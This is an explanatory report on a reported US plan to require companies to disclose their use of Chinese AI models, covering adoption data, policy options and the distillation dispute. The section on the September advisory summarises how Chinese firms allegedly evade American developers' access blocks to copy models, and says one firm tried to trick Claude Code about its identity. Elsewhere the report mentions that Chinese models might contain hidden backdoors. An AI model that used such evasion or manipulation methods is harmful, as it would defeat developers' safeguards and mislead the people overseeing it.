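# The US plan to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models

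## What Reuters reported about the disclosure plan

Several Chinese technology companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, publish capable artificial intelligence models that anyone may download. American companies use them because they cost less than the leading American products and perform well enough for many jobs. Some officials and members of Congress see this as a security risk and fear that American businesses will come to depend on Chinese technology. To address these concerns, the Trump administration was considering requiring American companies to say publicly when they use Chinese models, Reuters reported in November 2026.

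### The report of 18 November

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) cites three unnamed people who described discussions of the plan between the Treasury Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Companies such as Airbnb, which runs its automated customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen model, would have to disclose their use of Chinese AI on their websites. The three people said the plan was meant to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing.

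Reuters also called the idea a "name and shame" campaign that would let officials act while keeping to a broader stance against regulating AI. The story puts the phrase in quotation marks but doesn't attribute it to anyone, so it is safer to treat it as Reuters' description than as an official's.

Three separate sources are decent evidence that the discussions took place, but weaker evidence of how serious they were, since Reuters did not say where the three people worked, cited no document and gave no date for any meeting. The White House, the Treasury and Alibaba did not respond to requests for comment. Moonshot, the delivery company DoorDash, and SpaceX, which owns Anysphere, the maker of the AI coding tool Cursor, did not immediately respond. Airbnb and the Chinese Embassy in Washington gave statements, and Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee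 on China, welcomed the deliberations.

Reuters said it could not establish whether the idea was gaining support inside the administration or whether a formal rulemaking would follow. In that process, a federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues a final rule that binds companies. Without a rulemaking or an act of Congress, the requirement might be little more than a request.

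On several other points the story is silent:

- Which companies the plan would cover. "Companies such as Airbnb" could mean large consumer platforms, all listed companies, or any business with a website.
- Which uses would count. Airbnb's agent talks to customers, but many companies use AI only internally, to write software or sort documents.
- What a notice would have to contain: the bare fact of use, the name of the model, or the task it performs.
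- How far an American company could modify a Chinese model before the duty lapsed.
- What penalty, if any, would follow from posting nothing, and who would check.

Copies and summaries of the story name different companies, which has already caused some confusion about the plan's reach. In the full text, the three sources give only Airbnb as an example, both in the copy ChinaTechNews posted on 18 November and in the one the Singapore site AsiaOne ran on 20 November. The Jerusalem Post carried the same text on 18 November, but its summary line gives "Airbnb and Doordash" as the examples, while the body mentions only Airbnb at that point. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026), summarising the story the same day, listed Airbnb and Anysphere as companies that new rules would directly affect. Kommersant also wrote in its headline that the United States "will require" disclosure, which Reuters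 had not reported.

A likely explanation is that editors merged two parts of the article. Later in it, Reuters describes a congressional investigation whose leaders wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about their use of Chinese models. A disclosure rule could plausibly target all three, but only Airbnb's inclusion is consistently attributed to Reuters' sources.

The AsiaOne copy has one paragraph that the ChinaTechNews copy lacks. In it, Reuters discloses that its parent company, Thomson Reuters, uses a version of Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. Thomson Reuters is based in Canada, and the story also leaves unclear whether a rule for "US companies" would apply to a foreign company with a large American business.

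### Weights, fine-tuning, distillation and tokens

A language model consists mainly of a huge set of numbers, called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts text well. A computer then runs the finished model by using the weights and the user's text to calculate what should come next. Anyone who has the weights and powerful enough hardware can therefore run the model without help from the company that trained it.

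An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers. Developers can download such a model, modify it and run it themselves, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access to them over the internet. Companies often call open-weight models "open-source", as Airbnb did in its statement to Reuters. This looser term can mislead, because many developers publish the weights without the training data, so outsiders can run the model but don't have a full record of what shaped it.

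Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data to suit it to a task. A retailer might fine-tune a general model on old customer queries so that it answers in the company's style and can explain its returns policy. Fine-tuning changes the original model's weights, a little or a lot, and produces a derivative model, such as Thomson Reuters's retrained Qwen. Someone reading a notice that said only "Qwen" would learn which model the company started with, but not how the company had changed it.

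In distillation, a developer asks a strong model many questions, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. Because this requires only the strong model's outputs, it can copy some of the abilities of a model whose weights are private. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories of using distillation to "illicitly extract" the capabilities of its Claude models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*, though it accepts that distillation can also be a legitimate way to train AI.

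Much of the administration's grievance rests on this accusation. OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, accused China in April 2026 of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale". In July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctioning Chinese AI companies found to have stolen that property through distillation. Kratsios and Bessent head the two bodies that, according to Reuters, discussed the disclosure plan. Because distillation happens when a Chinese developer builds its model, a website notice from an American company using that model could affect the practice only indirectly, by reducing demand for the finished product.

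The last term, token, means a piece of text that a model processes as a unit, often shorter than a word. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the number of tokens going in and coming out. Token counts are also a common measure of a model's popularity, but they count the volume of text, so one heavy user can outweigh hundreds of light ones.

### Three ways to use a Chinese model

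The phrase "uses a Chinese AI model" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in who handles the data and who knows where the model came from.

The most direct way to use a Chinese model is through the developer's own service. An employee opens the developer's chatbot, or a company's software sends requests to the developer's computers. If those computers are in China, every document or customer message the company submits is also held there, at least while the model processes it. The developer can also withdraw the service, change the model or raise the price.

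A company can instead download the weights and run them on servers in the United States, whether its own or an American hosting provider's. The developer then doesn't need to receive any data, and may never learn that the company is using its model. Airbnb describes its own use this way. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, responded to lawmakers' concern about Americans' data by saying that Airbnb was not a customer of Alibaba and that Chinese companies had no access to its data, as Bloomberg reported in *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026). If that is right, Airbnb uses Alibaba's model without using Alibaba's service, which largely removes the worry about data flowing to China. However, Moolenaar told Reuters that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

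A company may also use a Chinese model through another vendor's product. Anysphere built Composer 2, the model in its Cursor coding tool, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. A bank whose programmers use Composer 2 is relying on a derivative of a Chinese model, though it has not downloaded Kimi or dealt with Moonshot. The bank might not know this, because it depends on Anysphere to disclose it. Anysphere acknowledged the connection in the spring of 2026. The Reuters report does not indicate whether a duty to disclose would fall on the vendor, the bank or both.

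A short website notice that a company "uses Chinese AI" would be accurate in each of these cases, but readers could not tell from it whether customer records were going to servers in China or staying in a data centre in Virginia. As reported, the plan does not distinguish between the two. Airbnb, the only example the sources gave, says it keeps its data away from the developer.

### The timing

Reuters published its story on a Wednesday. On Thursday, 19 November, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, where Trump was attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua confirmed the date and place in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two governments agreed there to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a relationship of "constructive strategic stability".

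It was the leaders' third meeting of the year, after Beijing in May and Washington in September. They expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami. Ng (2026) noted in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that their earlier talks had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was much easier for the two sides to discuss than AI or export controls on chips.

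An administration in that position had reason to prefer a measure that Beijing could overlook. This fits the motive that Reuters's sources described, but none of them is reported to have linked the plan to the summit, so the connection is an inference. The administration was not avoiding every step that might annoy China. On the day of the meeting, a new American rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But Washington had not imposed restrictions or punishment over Chinese models, and a disclosure rule would have been a mild first step.

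A controversy at Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, was adding to pressure for tougher measures. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November after reports of a relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. PBS News noted in *The Nvidia scandal is heightening America's AI rivalry with China* (2026) that Nvidia's chips had been central to the contest between the two countries well before then. By the eve of the summit, CBS News was describing a "widening scandal" in *Trump and Xi are set to meet in China* (2026). Reuters reported that the controversy had renewed calls in Washington for a harder line and drawn attention to unpunished cases of chip smuggling.

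Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Nvidia's board restored Huang to the post on 23 November. The episode does not directly affect whether American companies should use Qwen or Kimi, but it made inaction on Chinese technology harder to defend in the week when officials had most reason not to provoke Beijing. A disclosure rule offered a way to address both problems with little downside.

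### What followed

No official statement, denial or draft rule on the plan appears to have become public between 18 November and early December 2026. When AsiaOne republished the story on 20 November, it still reported that the White House and the Treasury had not responded. Officials may drop a proposal or keep working on it without announcing either, so the lack of an announcement proves little about the plan's fate.

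The closest thing to a follow-up was a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China published on 20 November. The committees had opened their investigation in April, so the report was not a response to the Reuters story. They had requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, received classified briefings, and met privately with federal agencies, industry representatives and academics.

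Their first finding is that businesses in many parts of the American economy have already adopted Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are difficult to detect. The chairmen explain in their foreword that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without revealing its origin, which makes a model much harder to trace than a radio on a mobile phone mast. One of the report's five groups of recommendations is titled "Know What Is Running". Others go well beyond disclosure and would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

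## How American companies use Chinese AI models

Companies rarely disclose which AI models they run. Congressional investigators and reporters have documented a handful of American users of Chinese models in some detail. For other companies, there are rough estimates based on download counts, traffic rankings and surveys. These estimates can differ widely without contradicting each other, because they measure different things. In estimates from the autumn of 2026, Chinese models accounted for 89% of American companies' spending on open-weight models, 41% of open-model downloads, and roughly 4% of American companies' total spending on AI models.

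### Airbnb, DoorDash and a federal website

The most detailed evidence comes from the joint report that two House committees published on 20 November. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), one of Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day. A disclosure rule that covered only customer-facing tools would miss the summaries, which draw on what customers have told the company and which guests have no way of noticing.

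DoorDash's use is more scattered. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, which are groups of related models released under one name, often in several sizes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash counted only "non-trivial" deployments, which it defined as those costing at least $5,000 in computing and serving. That is a small sum for a large company, so some of the 25 may be minor tools or pilot projects. The threshold also excludes brief trials and small models that cost little to run. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how much DoorDash depends on Chinese models, but it shows that the company's engineers use them routinely.

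The time a company would need to stop using a model is a better guide to its dependence. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately. Replacing a model can be easy when a program only sends it text and receives an answer. It takes longer when engineers have fine-tuned the model or built other software around its behaviour, because they must repeat the training and testing. DoorDash had some reason to make switching sound easy, because it gave this estimate to lawmakers who were worried about dependence.

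The third company the committees studied was Anysphere, whose Cursor coding tool contains a model built on Moonshot's Kimi. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory. The committees called the companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". They chose which companies to investigate, so the cases show how some American businesses use these models but not how many do.

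Other companies have announced their use themselves. Thomson Reuters is moving document-review tasks from Anthropic's Claude to an in-house model derived from Qwen, Nolan (2026) reported in August in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, previously customised closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but built its Harvey Tenet model on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Harvey reported that Tenet outperformed leading American models on complex legal tasks. Both companies presented the switch as a technical achievement, and neither seems to have seen a need to hide the Chinese origin.

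The federal government has used a Chinese model too. In September 2026 Reuters found a tool powered by Alibaba's Qwen on the website of the Federal Register, the government's daily record of new and proposed regulations. Visitors could use it to browse public comments, according to AsiaOne's *US government website used AI search tool from China* (2026). The tool disappeared on 16 September, around the time people began posting about it on social media. A week earlier, the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's models. The National Archives, which runs the site, did not respond to Reuters, and it was unclear when the tool first appeared.

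The comments were already public, so the tool was not handling sensitive government information. Reuters could confirm that the tool existed from screenshots and an archived copy of the site's source code. Outsiders cannot check in these ways for a model that a company uses internally, like the one that summarises Airbnb's support calls.

### Why free weights leave no payment trail

A company that uses Claude through Anthropic's own service opens an account, accepts a contract and pays for the tokens it uses, so both companies have records of the arrangement. But a company can download Qwen without opening an account with Alibaba or paying it. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese model developer and had paid none of them.

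Companies that pay no licence fee for a model still pay for computing. But a bill for rented chips can look much the same whether the chips run Qwen, an American model or software unrelated to AI, so someone who examined every invoice a company received might not discover which models it used. DoorDash had no licence fee to look up, so it used a threshold of $5,000 in running costs to decide which deployments mattered.

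Some of this use may become easier to trace. Nolan reported that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting Kimi K3, and wanted up to 30% of the revenue from services built on it. Such agreements would leave a record of contracts and payments, although the companies had not settled how to audit token use. The House Homeland Security Committee also noted that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Neither change would reveal much about models that companies have already downloaded, which they can keep running even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

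### What downloads and tokens count

The usual measures of AI use, such as tokens, spending and downloads, can give very different results. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper National Business Daily (岳, 2026), gives average prices of $0.70 per million tokens for closed models and $0.13 for open ones. At those prices, a company that sends 100 million tokens to a closed American model and 400 million to an open Chinese one pays $70 for the first and $52 for the second. The Chinese model accounts for 80% of the company's tokens, 43% of its spending and perhaps a single download. If the company runs the Chinese model on its own chips, the $52 becomes part of its general computing costs, and the model's share of recorded AI spending may fall to zero.

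The committees' 41% is the Chinese share of downloads over the preceding year on the leading open-model repository, presumably Hugging Face, the main site for publishing such models. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told the House select committee in April that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads there, and that developers were making more derivative models from Chinese bases than from American ones. Qwen had passed Meta's Llama in cumulative downloads worldwide by March, according to Reuters' *China’s open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* (2026).

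Download counts don't measure how much a model is used, however. A student in Brazil who tries a model once adds as much to the count as an American company that then uses it to serve millions of customers. An automated testing system that downloads the same model every night adds far more. The count also excludes closed models such as Claude, which nobody outside the developer can download, and misses companies that use a Chinese model through a hosting service or another vendor's product. The 41% is good evidence that developers around the world are interested in Chinese open models, but it doesn't show what share of American companies use them.

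Token rankings come closer to measuring actual use. The most widely cited is *LLM Rankings* from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. It ranks models by the number of tokens processed through the service. In *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, Chu (2026) reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that Chinese models took the top five places in the week of 5 to 11 October. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash came first with 41 trillion tokens, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came eighth with about 5 trillion.

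Chu reported totals of 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones, a ratio of more than four to one. But the platform processed 172 trillion tokens that week, so these totals leave out about 66 trillion, apparently because they cover only the nine most popular models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) attributes the equivalent totals for a later week to six Chinese and three American models in the top nine. The October figures therefore support the claim that Chinese models handled at least half of OpenRouter's traffic, but they don't establish a four-to-one lead across the platform.

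An analysis by the brokerage CLSA, which 东方财富网's *中国大模型狂揽Token消耗量65% 机构解读反超美国原因* (2026) summarised, found a lead of about two to one in September. It also compared tokens with money on the same platform:

| Models on OpenRouter | Tokens, January 2026 | Spending, January 2026 | Tokens, September 2026 | Spending, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 22% | 6% | 65% | 30% |
| American | 65% | 94% | 31% | 70% |

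American models received most of the spending in September, even though Chinese models processed about twice as much text. This is because Chinese models were cheaper, with prices that CLSA put about 80% below those of their leading American rivals. Chinese models quickly gained share in both spending and text processed.

OpenRouter's figures also exclude developers' own services, the large cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines, according to Yicai Global. A company that runs Qwen on servers it has arranged for itself, as Airbnb does, would not appear in them. The ranking covers users worldwide, so it does not show American companies separately. OpenRouter also probably attracts developers who like to compare prices and switch between models.

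Software agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now generate 80% of OpenRouter's tokens, so a few heavy users can quickly change the platform's model ranking. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Ranks First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that one new DeepSeek model processed 33.6 trillion tokens in the week ending 25 October. Four weeks later, the same model processed 65 trillion, almost a third of the platform's total.

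### What surveys of companies show

Surveys can focus on American businesses, which makes them more relevant to a disclosure rule. The largest recent one is in *2026* (2026), the annual report of Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 American business decision-makers between 8 and 26 September. Open models accounted for 19% of these businesses' token use, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending on models, down from 6%.

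Chinese models accounted for 89% of that 4%, with Kimi at 61%, DeepSeek at 15%, Z.ai's GLM at 11% and Qwen at 3%. The 89% figure made headlines in China, but the Chinese share of all model spending was about 3.6% (89% of 4%). The Chinese share of use is probably several times higher, since open models have a much larger share of tokens than of spending.

Qwen accounts for only 3% of model spending in the survey, even though it has more downloads than Llama and is the model behind Airbnb's support tools, Thomson Reuters's in-house system and the Federal Register's search tool. A likely reason is that companies often run Qwen themselves, so little of their use is counted as model spending. The committees also warned that spending figures can be a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

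The survey also misses Chinese models that executives don't know are in the products they buy. Its totals depend heavily on a few big spenders, so market shares measured in dollars describe those companies better than the typical business. The average company spent about 2.5 times what it had planned for AI, but the median company spent only about 1.2 times, according to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026).

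Chinese models appear to be spreading more slowly when measured by the share of companies using them instead of by dollars spent. Ramp, which tracks AI spending among its business customers, found that 6.1% of those paying for AI in July paid for a platform that serves open and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January, Nolan reported. By comparison, 43.5% paid for Anthropic and 39.7% for OpenAI. Ramp's measure misses companies that host models themselves, and it includes some that use these platforms only for American models.

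Large corporations seemed even more cautious at the start of the year. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 of the world's 2,000 largest companies for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that more than a third preferred closed models and that this preference was growing. The survey came out in January, before most of the growth on OpenRouter, so it may no longer describe these companies well.

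The popular statistic that around 80% of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models is too poorly documented to support a policy argument. Reuters attributed the figure to "some estimates" in a March story, which names no source for them and does not explain how anyone counted the start-ups or what qualified as use. The figure need not conflict with Ramp's, since AI start-ups are a small and unusual group of businesses.

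### Price, performance and the American alternatives

Companies that adopt Chinese models mostly give commercial reasons. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. Even the lawmakers investigating the practice acknowledged in their July letter to DoorDash that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

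Chinese models can have much lower list prices than American ones. In August, Z.ai announced that it would charge $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3-Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 cost roughly $10 per million tokens at the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about half that. A company handling 80,000 customer exchanges a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, would pay about $44 a day for GLM-5.3-Flash and about $2,000 for Fable 5.

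Few companies would use Fable 5 for that job, though, and American developers also sell cheaper models. At the survey's average prices, the same work would cost about $26 a day with open models and $140 with closed ones. Open models would still cost about a fifth as much, but a company the size of Airbnb would hardly choose a model to save $114 a day. The difference becomes important when agents process billions of tokens. Nolan's report suggests that many buyers were already economising, since Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, concluded that businesses will not pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough.

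Price matters less to a company that wants to fine-tune a model and keep a version that works, both of which open weights allow. Only 10% of AI developers fine-tuned models in 2026, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners, according to *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), an account of the Menlo survey by the Chinese news site 观察者网. So when a company has a customised model, another firm may have chosen the base model and fine-tuned it.

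Any open-weight model offers this kind of control, including American ones. Chan told the select committee that Google publishes its Gemma models, Nvidia its Nemotron family and OpenAI a few open models. Meta and Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, have released newer open models. However, the best American open model came tenth in the latest independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. Nolan reported that Hugging Face found a Chinese laboratory had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026. The recent American releases were generally smaller than Kimi K3 and less popular with developers.

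Chan attributed the shortage largely to incentives. American developers earn far more by selling access to closed models, so they have less reason to give their strongest models away. Meta was the main exception for years, and its Llama models were once the industry standard for open models. In the September survey, Llama was still the most popular American open model, with 7% of American companies' spending on open models, about a ninth of Kimi's share.

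## The case for disclosure, instead of a ban or before one

Supporters of a disclosure rule want it for different reasons. Administration officials see a public notice as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions, according to Reuters's sources. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chair the two House committees that investigated the matter, also want restrictions and regard disclosure as a step towards them. A notice alone will work only if it embarrasses companies or worries their customers enough to make the companies switch models. If a ban may follow, the notice matters more as a way for the government to learn where the models are used.

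### What the administration considered first

In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of an Axios report of 20 July, describes three other ideas. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered warning businesses about Chinese models. A proposed executive order would have made American companies that host Chinese models guarantee the models' security and accept liability if someone later compromised them. Commerce officials also circulated draft rules that would have used the government's supply chain security powers against Chinese open models.

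These ideas stalled when officials who worried about innovation objected to more regulation. Some of the ideas would have come close to a ban in practice, because a hosting company that faced open-ended liability for a model it got for free would have had good reason to stop offering it.

In April 2026, OSTP director Michael Kratsios accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The State Department then began raising the matter with foreign governments, Reuters reported. By 8 July, CNBC was reporting that the government wanted to limit companies' use of Chinese models (Cooper, 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, Engadget). One option was a procurement ban covering federal agencies and the companies that serve them, according to a passage of CNBC's report quoted by Slashdot.

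Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for such a ban the same month. Cotton argued that Chinese models might contain hidden backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances", according to Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions in July.

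Axios found that by then several opponents of tighter controls had left the administration and national security officials had gained influence. Even so, officials preferred gradual pressure to a formal ban. They planned to use government purchasing rules, the threat of Entity List placement and public campaigns about security weaknesses. One source called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. The November disclosure plan seems to continue this strategy, though nobody is reported to have linked the two.

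The threat of Entity List placement may be weaker than it sounds. The list mainly controls what American companies send to a foreign organisation, although the summary of the Axios report describes a listing as a way to block American access to a laboratory's technology. A company that downloads published weights sends the developer nothing. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.ai, is already on the list, and its GLM models still accounted for 11% of American companies' spending on open models in the Menlo Ventures survey. A listing can make it harder for a laboratory to buy American chips and may deter some customers, but it doesn't stop Americans from using models the laboratory has already released.

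In October the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems, according to the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order doesn't stop private companies from using DeepSeek, and it appears to let agencies use other Chinese models, such as the Qwen model behind the search tool that Reuters had found on the Federal Register's website a month earlier.

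### What the September advisory alleges

The government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They allege that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, in millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

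American developers block access from China and forbid customers to copy their models in this way. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies get round the blocks through a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which pass on requests and hide where they come from. The companies also send requests through cloud providers and resellers that conceal users' details, and buy premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When an American company blocks one route, software switches to another. The Chinese companies also check the quality of the answers, in case the American company has begun altering them to spoil the copy.

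The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but object to what they call its "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" use. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) also highlights this phrase. The agencies argue that copying is central to how the six companies build their models, and that it saves them a great deal of time and money. If so, the low prices that attract American businesses partly reflect work that American laboratories paid for. Supporters of disclosure can therefore argue that, even if the models are safe, some customers might think this unfair and not want to buy from a company that saves money by using them.

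The advisory gives specific examples of the alleged copying. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model on which the legal AI company Harvey built its Tenet model. They also allege that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into believing that it was a MiniMax product.

However, the agencies present these as conclusions. Their descriptions of DeepSeek and Moonshot name the American models involved and list the skills the companies wanted, but include no account records, request logs or sample outputs that an outsider could check. Intelligence agencies often withhold such material to protect their sources. Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese laboratories offers some support, since Anthropic can see who uses its service, but it competes with the companies it accuses.

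Some details of the agencies' accusation are hard to reconcile. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models they list as copied include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Later updates to V3 might explain the mismatch, or the agencies may have combined two periods. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI publishes that model's weights for anyone to use. These oddities would matter to an official who had to justify sanctions, though they don't refute the main accusation.

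The agencies allege that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the copying campaigns, but they don't allege that it ordered them.

The advisory makes a stronger case for acting against the Chinese developers than against their American users. Its three immediate recommendations are for American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, and share what they learn. None would require a business to stop using Qwen or Kimi.

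### Why a notice would suit the administration

Three federal agencies accused six companies of distillation two months after Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions for it. But by 18 November American officials had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies, according to Reuters. The Treasury may have wanted stronger evidence, but the autumn's meetings between Trump and Xi were probably also a reason.

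A website notice would avoid much of the diplomatic difficulty of sanctions. Sanctions would name a Chinese company in an official American decision, and Beijing could retaliate or ask Washington to reverse the decision in trade talks. A disclosure rule would apply to American companies, which could keep using Chinese models. The government would not have to prove that any particular developer had copied anything.

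A notice would also be easier to defend within an administration that opposes AI regulation. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". That complaint applies less to a notice, which leaves every model on the market. But if the notice worked as intended, some of the business that Chinese models lost would probably go to those laboratories.

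Beijing would probably react to a disclosure rule. When the House committees merely asked DoorDash for documents in the summer, Chinese experts called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers, according to Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026). In response to the disclosure plan, the Chinese Embassy told Reuters that politicising technology would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests", and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. But these are only statements, and officials who feared for the trade truce could accept them much more easily than new limits on Chinese exports.

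However, if the administration makes the notice mild enough for Beijing and American industry to tolerate, it may not change what companies do.

### The chairmen's argument from dependence

Moolenaar told Reuters that disclosure was "an important step in managing the potential risks" of Chinese open-weight models. Two days later the chairmen published their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which shows what they would like to see after disclosure. They argue in the foreword that American companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, will come to depend on them, and will then face worse terms and a costly effort to remove them.

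There is strong evidence that companies adopt Chinese models because they are cheap, and the chairmen blame the low prices partly on the Chinese state. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. China's State Council set "international influence" as a goal in a directive on open-source AI. State academy researchers wrote of combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that cheap products bring in users who then find it hard to leave.

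The State Council's directive is good evidence that Beijing wants Chinese models to spread. The academy researchers' phrase shows that some people close to the state have thought about dependence as a goal. Neither proves that Alibaba or Moonshot sets its prices with either goal in mind. Meta also gave away its Llama models for years, so free weights can be an ordinary commercial choice.

There is less evidence that companies cannot stop using Chinese models. DoorDash said it could replace most of what it used almost immediately, apart from one embedded model. A company may depend more on a developer's future models than on the one it already runs. Models go out of date quickly, so a business that has built its tools around Qwen will probably want the next Qwen, especially if no American open model is as good for the price. This is why the chairmen emphasize creating an American alternative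 so strongly.

They see signs that the terms are already getting worse, citing the stricter licences for some large users and reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. But companies keep the models they have already downloaded. A developer could refuse to supply Airbnb with an upgrade, but it couldn't switch off the company's current assistant. Export restrictions would also end the cheap supply that keeps American companies dependent, which would give them a strong reason to switch.

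Finally, the chairmen warn that, without early action, policymakers may face "another costly rip and replace effort". Much of that cost would arise only if Washington let companies build on Chinese models for years and then banned them. This is the chairmen's best argument for early disclosure, because it holds whatever Beijing intends. Officials would learn where the models were in use before deciding whether to ban them. Companies would have warning of a possible ban and could design their software to make switching models easy.

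Company notices would do little about some of the other dangers the chairmen describe. They report that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A criminal would not disclose using the model, and could download it whether or not Airbnb disclosed its use of Qwen. The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese military cyber training facility that required DeepSeek. The tender shows that the Chinese military values the model, but it reveals little about the risk to an American company that runs it, because anyone can download an open model.

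### How far the Huawei comparison holds

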